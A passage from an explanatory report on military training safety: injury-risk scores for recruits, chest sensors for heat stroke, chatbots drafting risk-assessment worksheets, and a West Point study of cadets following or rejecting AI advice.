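| Days since screening | Soldiers injured | Of these, in the top quarter | Top quarter's injury rate compared with the bottom quarter's |
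|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 86 | 51 (59%) | 9.4 times |
| 90 | 226 | 111 (49%) | 5.3 times |
| 180 | 356 | 155 (44%) | 4.7 times |
| 365 | 511 | 189 (37%) | 3.6 times |

The score is most useful in the first month, perhaps partly because a soldier whose knee hurts on landing is already injured and gets the diagnosis a week or two later. Finding that soldier early is worthwhile, but it isn't really a forecast. By the end of the year, most of the injured soldiers had come from outside the top quarter of scores.

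### What a typical score means for a company of 200

Researchers usually summarise accuracy with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen injured trainee a higher score than a randomly chosen uninjured one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The Cox model's AUC was 0.73 at 30 days and 0.70 at 180 days.

The number of people a model flags depends on the cut-off, so a commander can't work it out from the AUC alone. Foulis, Proctor and colleagues (2025) published results for two cut-offs in *Model for Musculoskeletal Injury Risk Factors Among US Army Basic Combat Trainees*. Their model, which also had an AUC of 0.70, covered 2,988 recruits, about half of whom were injured during the ten-week course or the six weeks after it. The model rated recruits amber if their predicted risk was above 48 percent and red if it was above 74 percent.

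In a company of 200 with the same injury rate, 100 recruits would get hurt, and the results would look like this:

| | Amber or red | Red only |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits flagged | 101 | 20 |
| Flagged and injured | 66 | 17 |
| Flagged but not injured | 35 | 3 |
| Injured but not flagged | 34 | 83 |

Picking 101 recruits at random would include about 50 of the injured, so the model finds about 16 more. A red rating is much more reliable, but five in six injured recruits don't get one.

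A green rating doesn't mean a trainee is safe either. Foulis and colleagues give the example of a fit 20-year-old man with a green rating whose predicted risk of injury is 46 percent, which is higher than the 40 percent of men in the study who were injured.

"Injury" is also a broad category here. The most common diagnoses were for pain, followed by sprained ankles and feet. If a commander cared only about an injury that affects 10 recruits in 200, a model with the same error rates would flag about 7 of them, along with 67 recruits who would not get it.

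### Have newer models done better?

The newer results are not clearly better. Foulis and colleagues took blood samples, scanned recruits' bones and measured their grit, then kept 27 of the 45 variables they considered. Despite the extra measurements, their AUC was about the same as the one Bird and colleagues got mostly from a questionnaire, though the two studies aren't directly comparable because their groups of soldiers differed.

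Much of the newer model's accuracy comes from one variable, sex. Women made up 49 percent of the injured recruits and 25 percent of the uninjured, so a model using sex alone would have an AUC of about 0.62. The other 26 variables raise it to 0.70.

Results from New Zealand were weaker. *Can Baseline Recruit Characteristics Predict Actual Injuries* (2025) describes a model that predicts leg injuries from a timed run and a balance test. The model correctly classified 87 of 114 injured recruits but only 36 of 88 uninjured ones. Its overall accuracy was 61 percent, compared with 56 percent for predicting that every recruit would be injured.

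Models for a single kind of injury can do better. Shaw, Newman and colleagues built a model to predict shin pain using data from Australian officer cadets and tested it on a separate military population (*Externally validated machine learning algorithm accurately predicts medial tibial stress syndrome*). Bird and colleagues report that its AUC among Australian Navy recruits was 0.92. Shin pain from overuse probably has fewer causes than the mixture of sprains, fractures and sore backs in the American studies.

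Testing on new groups matters because a model can fit the people it was built on and do worse on the next intake. Foulis and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such testing was under way. In civilian sport, the AUC of a knee-injury model in *Can Field-Based Screening Predict ACL Injury Risk in Women Footballers?* fell from 0.78 to 0.67 among new players. The new group was so small that the true figure could be no better than chance. The model also overestimated the players' risk, so a fixed cut-off would have flagged too many of them. Few sports models are tested on new groups, according to *Injury Prediction and Risk Modelling in Team Sports Using Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review.

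### How a chest sensor estimates body heat

Heat stroke is much rarer than a sprain, but it can kill within hours. *Heat exhaustion and heat stroke among U.S. active component service members* (2026) reports that US forces had 518 cases of heat stroke in 2025, and that recruits had 3.5 times the rate of other enlisted personnel. The Defense Health Agency's *The rise in severe heat illness* (2026) reports that 86 percent of heat strokes caused by exertion from 2019 to 2025 happened on foot marches and runs. That makes it fairly easy to decide when soldiers should wear a sensor.

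The most accurate ways to measure core temperature are a rectal probe or a swallowed sensor, and neither is practical for a whole company. Some Army and Marine Corps units use the Heat Illness Prevention System (HIPS), a chest sensor that measures heart rate, skin temperature and movement. It estimates core temperature from heart rate, which rises as the body works harder and sends more blood to the skin to cool it. Software updates the estimate step by step:

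new estimate = old estimate + K × (measured heart rate − expected heart rate)

The expected heart rate is the usual one at the previous estimated temperature, and K determines how much one reading can change the estimate. In an invented example, a soldier's last estimated temperature is 38.0 °C and the expected heart rate is 120 beats per minute. If the sensor measures 150 and K is 0.001, the new estimate is 38.03 °C. K is small because core temperature changes slowly, so one steep hill should barely affect the estimate, while a long, hard march should raise it a lot.

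The widely used heart-rate method of estimating core body temperature is less accurate outside the conditions in which its developers tested it. *Data-driven estimation of core body temperature during physical activity under heat exposure* (Zhao, Li and Bergmann, 2026) tested the method on two new datasets. Earlier studies had typically reported errors of 0.21 to 0.41 °C. The error was 0.41 °C for people walking on a treadmill and 0.66 °C for people cycling, who wore light athletic clothing in one session and firefighting gear in another. With an error of 0.66 °C, a dangerously hot soldier's estimated temperature could easily fall below the alarm threshold.

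HIPS therefore also tracks how people walk. It learns each person's normal gait during the march and checks for a wobble, because heat stroke affects the part of the brain that coordinates movement. According to Task & Purpose's *Army's wearable sensors detect early signs of severe heat injuries*, the system warns of possible heat stroke when a soldier's steps start to drag and their estimated temperature passes 40 °C (104 °F). An app shows each person's status as green, yellow or red.

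### Missed cases and false alarms

In one field trial, 1,806 US personnel wore chest sensors on timed runs and loaded marches, and six had heat stroke. An alarm based on temperature and gait identified all six at least three and a half minutes before they collapsed. It also raised 209 false alarms in 3,416 other recordings, or about 6 percent, so only one alarm in 36 was for heat stroke. At that rate, a march of 150 soldiers would produce about nine false alarms, which the researchers thought medics could handle. Requiring five minutes' warning would have tripled the false alarms.

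The researchers set the threshold after the event so that it would catch all six cases, which makes the lack of missed cases weaker evidence than it seems. Six is also so few that a system that detects only 60 percent of heat strokes would still catch them all about one time in 20.

A trial at the Air Force's special warfare course in San Antonio in 2021 went much worse. The 1,364 trainees wore a commercial sensor that relied on estimated temperature and sounded an alarm at 39.7 °C. It detected only two of ten heat strokes, with about 500 alarms for those two. Temperature alone seems to be a poor guide, since two soldiers in the first trial collapsed with estimates of only about 39.2 °C.

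Developers have since reported better results, but their evidence has important gaps. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Monitoring System for Preventing Heat Illness* (2024) reports that HIPS predicted every heat stroke and 70 percent of other heat injuries in data from more than 14,000 people. It gives no false-alarm rate, and a system that sounds the alarm often enough can catch every case. *Early Prediction of Impending Exertional Heat Stroke With Wearable Multimodal Sensing* (Yaldiz, Buller and colleagues, 2023) reports predicting heat stroke 33 to 69 minutes before collapse, long enough to slow a soldier down. But the study had only three cases, and a method that predicts only half of heat strokes would still predict all three one time in eight.

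### Sensors and weather tables

Commanders already have a simpler tool in tables that set work and rest times based on air temperature, humidity, sun and wind. At the red-flag level of 88 °F, for example, soldiers who haven't adjusted to the heat may do no more than six hours of strenuous work a day, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wearable device helps predict heat illness during intense training* (2024). Task & Purpose reports that the rate of heat illness halved when the Marine Corps introduced a heat index at its Parris Island recruit depot in 1956. The drop may have had other causes too, but wearable sensors have no comparable result.

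However, a table can't distinguish between two soldiers on the same march. In *Managing risk by the weakest link* (2015), Hunt, Caldwell and colleagues tested 37 Australian infantrymen on a march of up to 10 km with 40 kg of equipment, in weather close to the Army's limit, which commanders had complained was too strict. Twenty-three men finished, nine dropped out with symptoms of heat exhaustion, and researchers stopped five whose core temperature had passed 39 °C. Cancelling the march would have protected those 14 men but deprived the other 23 of training.

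The five who overheated reported symptoms hardly more severe than those of the men who finished, so an instructor who relied on complaints could have missed them. A temperature alarm set at 39 °C would have missed the nine who felt ill, so a unit that uses a sensor still needs instructors who watch the trainees and ask how they feel.

Tables also fail on cool days. All six heat strokes in the American field trial happened before dawn, when the tables required no change to the work, and in two cases the air was below 15 °C. Lieutenant Colonel David DeGroot, who directs the Army Heat Center, blames motivation for many cases. In Defense One's *New science on heat is changing the future of soldiering* (2026), he warns that soldiers who try for a personal best on every march run a much higher risk. Sensors are most useful for these soldiers. DeGroot expects wearables to detect heat stroke up to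 12 minutes sooner, but not necessarily to prevent it. Tables are still better for planning because a commander can consult them before anyone gets hot.

It is too early to tell whether the devices are reducing harm. Heat strokes rose from 471 in 2024 to 518 in 2025, but not every unit uses sensors. In *Military heatstroke cases still on the rise as units push tech, awareness*, Alexis Maule, an epidemiologist at the Defense Health Agency, says medics may simply be recognising more cases.

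### Adapt, refer or exclude

After a heat alarm, someone should quickly stop the soldier, check for confusion, take a proper temperature and start cooling if necessary. If the alarm is false, the soldier loses a few minutes and perhaps a good march time, which is a small loss compared with the danger of waiting.

An injury score gives the commander weeks to act and three options, the mildest of which is to adapt training. Foulis and colleagues suggest closer monitoring for recruits at higher risk, and help with fitness, sleep and nutrition before the course starts. Recruits who had been running three or four times a week got hurt less than those who ran less often or more often. It therefore makes sense to send recruits a gradual running plan, though the study didn't test whether changing people's habits prevents injuries.

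The second option is to refer the soldier to a clinician, which Bird and colleagues recommend for the top quarter. In their test group, that would have meant examining 247 soldiers, 155 of whom were injured within 180 days. Another 201 injuries occurred among the 740 soldiers who would not have been examined, so soldiers outside the top quarter still need an easy way to get help. The examinations also have not yet been shown to prevent injuries. Forces News reports that researchers on a British project plan to use machine learning to develop personalised prevention for Army recruits and then test it.

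Exclusion is the hardest to justify. Turning away everyone rated amber or red would exclude half of the company's 200 recruits, including 35 who would have stayed healthy. Turning away only those rated red would exclude far fewer, but many of their injuries would be minor, and an injured recruit can still become a good soldier. *Selecting force plate tests and metrics to complement physical preparation strategies* (2026), which concerns strenuous military courses, advises testing any cut-off on independent military groups before using it to select candidates. A short delay to build up fitness is easier to defend than rejection, provided the recruit gets a place on a later course.

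### Fairness between women and men

Women in basic training get injured more often than men, so a model that predicts injuries will flag a larger share of them. In Bird and colleagues' test group, about 54 percent of the women were in the top quarter for predicted risk, compared with 21 percent of the men. One objection is that this marks women as liabilities because of their sex. The reply is that ignoring a real difference would leave more injured women without help.

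Foulis and colleagues also built separate models for women and men, with different cut-offs. The table applies their results to 100 women and 100 men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk needed for amber | 64% | 41% |
| Injured | 66 | 40 |
| Injured and flagged | 44 | 22 |
| Uninjured but flagged | 16 | 22 |
| Injured but missed | 22 | 18 |

Under these cut-offs, a woman with a 60 percent risk is rated green and a man with a 45 percent risk is rated amber. If amber means a visit to a physiotherapist, that seems unfair to the woman, who needs it more. A shared cut-off would fix this but flag many more women. If amber meant exclusion, a shared cut-off would exclude many women, while separate ones would hold men to a stricter standard. The dispute over cut-offs is much easier to settle when flagged trainees are only offered help.

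Adjusting the model can't make every measure equal for men and women. If it correctly flagged 66 percent of the injured and wrongly flagged 35 percent of the uninjured in both groups, 79 percent of flagged women would get hurt but only 56 percent of flagged men. An army has to choose which measure should be equal for each decision. It should also check that the model has been tested on both sexes. *Development of a Prediction Model for Stress Fracture*, a 2017 study of Royal Marines recruits, included no women.

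Race raises a similar problem, but the evidence is much thinner. Soldiers recorded as "other" had the highest hazard ratio in Bird and colleagues' model, 3.3, but the test group included only about seven of them. Soldiers can't view or edit how their race is recorded, and earlier studies disagree about which groups face more risk. Using the category to decide anyone's training would be hard to defend.

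### Privacy and hidden symptoms

USARIEM's *Life-saving technology may help prevent deadly heat injuries for troops* describes HIPS, which shows a unit's leaders each person's heart rate and estimated temperature live. Supporters can fairly argue that the person able to stop a march needs this information at once. But heart-rate records may reveal poor fitness or illness, and a commander could later use them to decide who gets a desirable post. One answer is to show instructors only a colour-coded risk level, keep the detailed readings with medical staff and delete them after a set time. Injury-risk scores are less urgent, so a clinician could hold them and tell the commander only which activities the soldier should avoid.

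Privacy also affects accuracy, because the questionnaire works only if soldiers answer honestly. A soldier with pain in all three movement tests and a recent injury has 3.3 times (2.2 × 1.5) the hazard of a similar soldier with neither. Denying both could cut that soldier's predicted hazard by 70 percent. A recruit who expects to lose a place on the course by reporting pain or an injury has a strong reason to deny it.

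Medical records show only the injuries that soldiers took to a clinic. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Injuries During Army Basic Military Training* (2024), Gibson, Drain and colleagues warn that the usual methods may undercount injuries among recruits. A model trained on clinic visits may partly predict who asks for help rather than who gets injured. If women report pain more readily than men, for example, the model would exaggerate the difference in their injury risk.

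Sensors depend less on soldiers' honesty, because an unsteady gait is harder to hide than feeling ill. The best way to get honest answers on questionnaires is probably to promise recruits that a high score will bring treatment and won't by itself end their training. The army could check whether recruits believe this promise. If far fewer report pain once scores have consequences, but just as many visit the clinic a month later, they have probably started hiding their pain.

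## Can a chatbot write a sound risk assessment for training?

A chatbot can draft a useful list of hazards in a minute or two, but a commander shouldn't sign its worksheet without checking it. In civilian tests, language models were fairly good at suggesting what might go wrong but poor at judging how serious it was. They also have no information about tonight's river conditions or how much the soldiers slept last night unless somebody types it in. The evidence is mostly indirect, but it favours having leaders list the hazards themselves before asking the chatbot what they missed.

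### Millions of users and very little evidence

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its secure site for commercial chatbots, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. By the end of August 2026, when the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok, 1.7 million of its 3 million workers had used the site, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A few weeks later, Graham (2026) reported that *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

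The Army also keeps its own chatbot, CamoGPT, which it began prototyping in 2024. DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* reports that thousands of people use it daily and that it draws on Army doctrine and training materials. The Army now treats CamoGPT mainly as a research platform and offers more than 23 commercial models through a separate workspace.

Any of these tools can fill in a DD Form 2977, but nobody has published how often soldiers use them for that or how good the results are. Official guidance is general. The U.S. Army (2024) tells commands in a memo to weigh the benefits of generative AI against its risks. Pharathikoune (2025), in *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT*, offers sample prompts for the Center for Army Lessons Learned and insists that an expert validate every answer. The prompts cover subjects such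 as convoy routes and ammunition, but none is for a training risk worksheet.

One unofficial collection of prompts written for Marines includes a template for the form, with an estimated drafting time of two minutes. The user supplies the known hazards, and the template includes an instruction for the chatbot to mark any it adds as suggestions. The template is evidence that somebody expects Marines to draft worksheets this way, but it doesn't show how many do.

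Most accounts from units describe using AI for paperwork other than risk assessments. A brigade staff writing for the Modern War Institute used an AI tool to pull tasks and assumptions out of planning documents. The operations officer could bring a working product to a briefing instead of marked-up notes, but the staff wrote that risks "still required human assessment." An Air Force leader told DefenseScoop that they wouldn't use GenAI.mil until someone specified which workflows it was for.

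### What civilian experiments found

With so little military evidence, the best guide is civilian safety work, where people also list hazards, rate them and choose controls.

The most encouraging result is for listing hazards. *Harnessing the power of ChatGPT to promote Construction Hazard Prevention through Design* (Uddin, Albert and Tamanna, 2024) reports a randomised experiment in which 162 engineering students looked for construction hazards with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT found about 40 percent more. The students probably had little experience of building sites, so they may resemble a new lieutenant more than a sergeant who has run the same exercise ten times. The study came out in October 2024, so the students used a version of ChatGPT that is now at least two years old.

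Models working alone did much worse. Chaudhary, Uddin and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0, on 16 photographs of construction work in *How Reliable Are Large Language Models?* A panel of 17 safety experts had found 120 hazards in the photographs. On average, the models found 30 percent of them, and only 31 percent of the hazards the models listed matched the experts' list. The models did especially badly on noise and weather, which are hard to show in a photograph.

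The two results are compatible, because a list that covers only 30 percent of the hazards can still help someone who would have missed the ones it includes. However, Chaudhary and colleagues note that in earlier studies, untrained people recognised about as many hazards as the models did and overlooked similar kinds. Combining their lists doesn't help where people and models miss the same hazards.

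*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder task. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, engineers work through a plant's pipes and vessels and ask what would happen if, for example, the flow stopped or reversed. The researchers gave the same plant diagram to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini and compared their worksheets with one written by experts. All four models scored above 86 percent for similarity to the expert worksheet, but only 19 to 37 percent of their scenarios were valid.

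Those figures can both be right because similar wording can describe different physical events. "The valve sticks open and the tank overflows" differs by one word from "the valve sticks shut and the tank overflows", but for a given valve only one may be possible. An officer who skims a worksheet before approving it is also judging mostly by its wording.

The models' safeguards were mostly procedures, such as instructions and checks. This is a weakness in a military worksheet too, because the Army prefers removing a hazard to telling people to be careful around it.

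In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, the study closest to military equipment, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) analysed a portable water plant that can be deployed in the field. They guided a language model through the analysis in several steps, gave it examples to follow, and had experts on the system review the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. They treat the model as an aid in the early stages of finding hazards, and still advise caution. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (2025), product safety professionals similarly found ChatGPT better at brainstorming than at giving guidance, which they thought too generic and occasionally outlandish.

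### Newer models still misjudge the risk

Most of those experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, while GenAI.mil had already moved to Gemini 3.1 Pro when DefenseScoop described its upgrades. Newer models might do better. The best check is *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on real safety analyses from the car industry.

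Every case involved a car accelerating when it shouldn't, in varying traffic, weather and road layouts. An engineer rates how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. A table then converts the three ratings into a safety class, much as the Army's matrix converts two ratings into a risk level. Two engineers had reviewed each case independently, agreeing about 90 percent of the time, and a third had settled their differences.

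The models almost always identified the people in danger, but they did poorly at explaining how the event would unfold in that particular situation. The best score for this was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers found that the models often left out important details of the scenario that were in the request.

The models also rated the risk badly. The best one scored 0.26 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare, dangerous classes the same weight as common ones. The models wrongly decided that 15 percent of the cases in the dangerous classes needed no special safety measures. When the researchers asked them to write out their reasoning first, that share rose to 41 percent, and in the most dangerous class it rose from 11 to 39 percent.

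That is awkward for a commander, because asking for the reasoning is a natural way to check a rating. When models were asked for their reasoning here, they made more of the most serious errors. Asking did raise several models' overall accuracy, but probably only because many cases belonged in the lowest class.

In a cybersecurity study, *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models also rated risk lower than human experts did, giving 18 scenarios an average rating of 1.94 compared with the experts' 3.60. This evidence comes from cars and computer networks rather than military training, and models might underrate the risk of a road march by less, or by more. Until somebody tests this, a planner should treat a chatbot's risk level as the least reliable part of its draft.

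### A night drive across a river

In an invented example, a transport platoon plans to drive eight trucks 40 km in the dark with night-vision goggles and ford a river at about 10 pm. The trucks can safely cross water up to 80 cm deep. A sergeant asks a chatbot to fill in the risk assessment form for "a night driving exercise with a river crossing". The table compares a plausible chatbot draft with what the platoon could find out for itself.

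| Hazard in the draft | Control in the draft | What the unit knows |
|---|---|---|
| Collision or rollover in the dark | Keep speed low and spacing wide | Part of the track's edge collapsed last week |
| Tired drivers | Make sure drivers are rested | Two drivers came off guard duty and slept four hours |
| Truck stalls or is swept away in the river | Check the depth before crossing | The water was 50 cm deep at noon and 70 cm at 6 pm |
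| Loss of communication | Test radios before departure | The radio in truck 7 is broken |

The draft lists the right four hazards, which would help a platoon leader who had forgotten one of them. All the controls are sensible, but they are instructions for the unit to find things out, and the draft lowers the residual risk as though the unit had already done so and the answers were favourable.

The river is the clearest case. At 6 pm the water is 10 cm below the trucks' limit, so a sergeant who checks then could tick the box. If it keeps rising at the same rate, it will reach the limit at 9 pm, an hour before the trucks arrive. The draft rates a drowning as catastrophic but unlikely, which is a medium risk on the Army's matrix. With the river rising, "occasional" is a fairer estimate, which makes the risk high. A high rating would normally send the decision to a more senior officer, so a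 draft that underrates the risk can also leave the decision with someone who lacks the authority to make it.

The hazards also make each other worse. Suppose one of the tired drivers is in truck 7. If the officer on the riverbank decides to stop the crossing, that driver needs the message most but can't receive it by radio. Yet each problem looks tolerable alone. The 6 pm reading is under the limit, four hours' sleep may satisfy the unit's rule, and seven of the eight radios work.

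Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tested nearly the same weakness by giving sensor readings to five models, most of them older, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models almost always noticed when one reading passed its safety limit. They consistently failed to give a precautionary warning when several readings were high but each was below its limit.

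Controls can also interfere with one another. Driving slowly makes a collision less likely but lengthens the drive, which further tires the two drivers and gives the river more time to rise. Catching this requires rechecking earlier rows of the worksheet. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini failed to consider a system as a whole or follow up on their earlier answers.

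A platoon leader who knows the facts in the right-hand column has better options than any in the draft. The platoon could cross at 7 pm, drop the crossing, replace the two tired drivers, or leave truck 7 behind.

### Which mistakes will better models fix?

Some of the draft's faults come from the model. If the sergeant had typed in both river readings and the fording limit, a good model should have worked out when the water would get too deep. It should also have connected the tired driver with the broken radio and accounted for the effect of slow driving on the timetable. The models in Wu and colleagues' test often failed to use facts in the request, but later models may well do better.

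Other faults come from missing documents. A chatbot can't look up the trucks' fording limit if nobody has given it the vehicle manual. Better-connected tools would fix these faults, and the Army is building some. Tradewind AI describes shared workspaces in CamoGPT where a unit can keep its own files and prompts. The U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* describes a system meant to give soldiers quick answers and lessons learned across the force. The Army planned to launch it in autumn 2026. A tool with access to a public river gauge could also follow the water level by itself.

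The remaining information isn't in any document until somebody asks the drivers how long they slept, tries the radio in truck 7 and looks at the track in the dark. A better model can't replace these checks. The information also goes out of date, so a worksheet that was accurate at 6 pm could be dangerously wrong by 9 pm.

A chatbot can still help by asking questions. The U.S. Army's *361st TPASE commander leads AI in Army public affairs operations class* describes an instructor who taught students to end a request by telling the chatbot to interview them before it writes anything. For the night drive, good questions would be how deep the river is now, whether it is rising, and which driver slept least. Any question the sergeant can't answer shows what to check before dark.

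Security rules can keep a planner from giving the chatbot enough detail. The Marine prompt collection tells users to remove names and unit details before they paste anything in. That is prudent, but if they remove too much, they get the generic draft again. GenAI.mil eases the problem because the Pentagon allows sensitive unclassified information in its versions of ChatGPT and Grok. The river's depth and a driver's hours of sleep should rarely be secret in a training exercise, and a planner can write "driver 7" instead of a name.

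### A prompt for thought or a substitute for it?

Using a chatbot is easier to justify when the leader would otherwise put a new date on last year's worksheet. The Kansas worksheet left out heat, which a chatbot would very probably have suggested, and a leader could have read the suggestion in a few seconds. New leaders would gain the most, as the engineering students did.

But units already have a simpler source of reminders. The Joint Risk Assessment Tool (JRAT) lets a planner choose a mission type and then pick hazards and controls from prepared lists. The U.S. Navy reports that the tool uses the same DD Form 2977, and Naval Safety Command's *JRAT Flyer* adds that it displays summaries of past accidents on similar missions. People wrote the lists and the accidents really happened, though a planner can still copy from them as thoughtlessly as from a chatbot. A chatbot should be better at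 fitting the hazards to the particular exercise, but the models in these tests were weak at that.

The case against chatbots is that they make a thoughtless worksheet harder to spot. A copied form often contains obvious errors, such as an old date, the wrong river or a vehicle the unit no longer has. A chatbot will get these details right if the request includes them. In Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), the retired Army pilot Crispin Burke writes that ChatGPT can turn nothing into a "70% product" in seconds, and that catching its errors takes knowledge of the subject. Burke is writing mainly about evaluations and awards, where the missing 30 percent is embarrassing, but in a risk worksheet it could include a hazard such as a river.

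Which of these effects is stronger probably depends on whether the analyst or the AI writes the first draft. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, compares ways of combining a safety analyst with an AI and argues that reading the AI's draft first narrows the analyst's search for hazards. The draft sets the categories people think in, and they check the hazards it lists instead of looking for ones it missed. They also doubt hazards the AI didn't mention, and managers allow them less time because the draft came so quickly. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60 to 70 percent of their effort on checking the draft and the rest on their own search.

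That estimate allows a rough comparison, though it isn't a measurement. Suppose an exercise has 20 hazards and the leaders would find 12 of them unaided. With a draft in front of them, they search with 35 percent of their usual effort and find proportionately fewer of the hazards the draft missed.

| Way of working | Hazards found if the chatbot lists 10 of the 20 | Hazards found if it lists 6 of the 20 |
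|---|---|---|
| Leaders alone | 12 | 12 |
| Chatbot's draft first, then leaders review it | 12 | 9 |
| Leaders' own list first, then the chatbot's | 16 | 14 |

In the left-hand column, the leaders gain nothing by reviewing a draft, because their weaker search cancels out the chatbot's contribution. A draft that lists only 6 of the hazards, the same 30 percent as in the photograph test, leaves them worse off than having no chatbot. If they write their own list first, they start with 12 hazards and can only add to them.

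Two assumptions behind the table favour the chatbot. One is that its misses are unrelated to the leaders', and the other is that leaders recognise every good suggestion and discard every bad one. If people and models overlook the same hazards, the table's figure of 16 might be nearer 13. Leaders would also have to read the bad suggestions. In the HAZOP study, Gemini wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet, and more than 20 of those would be wrong even at the study's best validity rate.

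Starting with the leaders' list saves less time than starting with a chatbot's draft. A chatbot's draft and a quick review may be good enough for a routine classroom lesson, but the main purpose of a risk assessment for a night river crossing is to make leaders spend time thinking about the risks.

For the night drive, the platoon leader and sergeants should spend ten minutes writing down hazards, using the river readings, the sleep hours and the state of the radios. They should then give the chatbot their list and the facts behind it, and ask it for missing hazards and ways the listed ones could combine. They should keep any suggestion that makes sense, but not delete a hazard because the chatbot left it out. They should set the risk levels themselves. The chatbot can type up the final assessment, provided someone checks that it hasn't dropped a hazard or understated its risk.

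The Army could test this cheaply in about a day, without waiting for accidents. It could give 150 lieutenants the same invented exercise, with facts such as the rising river buried in the briefing papers, and randomly assign them to work alone, review a chatbot's draft, or list the hazards themselves before reviewing the draft. Experienced instructors, who wouldn't know which method each lieutenant had used, would count the planted hazards each worksheet included and judge whether the risk levels were right.

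## When do commanders follow wrong advice or reject right advice?

No published experiment shows how often experienced commanders wrongly follow or reject a machine's advice about training risks. The closest evidence comes from cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians of about the same age. However, the cadets were identifying aircraft, and the experiment didn't test whether people skip a check because the machine gave no warning, which is the most tempting mistake after a low-risk rating.

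Automation bias is relying on a machine too much, and it can lead to two kinds of error. A commander makes an error of omission by skipping a check because of that reliance. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a wing commander moves an inspector from a squadron with worn gearboxes to one whose risk the model overstates. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

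### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 civilians. The cadets were recruited from a compulsory course and volunteered in May 2025 in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The civilians had taken the same test in 2022 as part of a larger survey in nine countries. To match the cadets, the researchers used only civilians who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

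Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by looking at the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They practised on five aircraft, with feedback and no time limit. Then they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. A typical round went like this:

1. The participant chose "friendly" or "enemy".
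2. An adviser, which was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, gave its own identification.
3. A note explained that the adviser had been through extensive testing and training, or that it was still being tested and trained.
4. The participant kept the first answer or changed it.

The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right or wrong. With two kinds of adviser and two levels of testing, this made eight conditions. In a ninth condition, participants learned that their team couldn't reach them, so they got no advice and no chance to change their answer.

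The researchers counted errors only for AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

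The percentages in the last row come from a logistic regression and are about twice those in the second row because they cover only the rounds with wrong advice, about half of the total. Dividing the cadets' 20 errors by those 258 rounds instead of all 516 gives 7.8 percent, and the same calculation for civilians gives 18 percent. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Its margins of error are fairly wide, at 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians, but they don't overlap.

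The higher figures are more useful to a commander because they show what happens when the machine is wrong, while the lower ones would change if the machine made fewer mistakes.

### Did both groups reject right advice equally often?

The 45 percent figures for cadets and civilians probably include many people who agreed with the advice, so they may not show that the two groups were equally stubborn. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included nearly all of them, not just those in which the adviser disagreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right at first, received right advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

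The practice scores, 77 percent for cadets and 52 percent for civilians, allow a rough correction. About 258 of the cadets' rounds had right advice. If the cadets' first answers were right in 77 percent of these, they were wrong in about 59. The cadets changed their answer in 29 rounds, so when their first answer was wrong, they rejected right advice about half the time. By the same calculation, civilians rejected it about 80 percent of the time. Neither figure is reliable, because the real rounds were harder than the practice, but the cadets may well have been better at both accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice.

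Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer. The two need different responses, because the software's track record might persuade an officer who distrusts it, while an overconfident officer would ignore a human adviser too.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, but they didn't test this explanation. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were more sceptical of it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the civilians clearly tended to agree. But in the regression, a person's background in AI, opinion of AI and practice score all failed to predict whether they followed wrong advice.

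The groups also differed in ways that are harder to adjust for. The civilians came from nine countries, had no stake in learning to identify aircraft, and took the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. West Point may attract people who are slow to change their minds. Testing cadets before and after a course on AI would measure the effect of training better than comparing them with civilians.

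In an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when a note described the adviser as extensively tested, while it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The researchers regard this as a sign of good judgement, and it is usually sensible to trust a tested tool more. But they set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. The cadets had no way to check the claim about testing, just as commanders who read that the Air Force's forecast caught 82 percent of Class A mishaps can't check that figure.

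### What is known about more experienced officers

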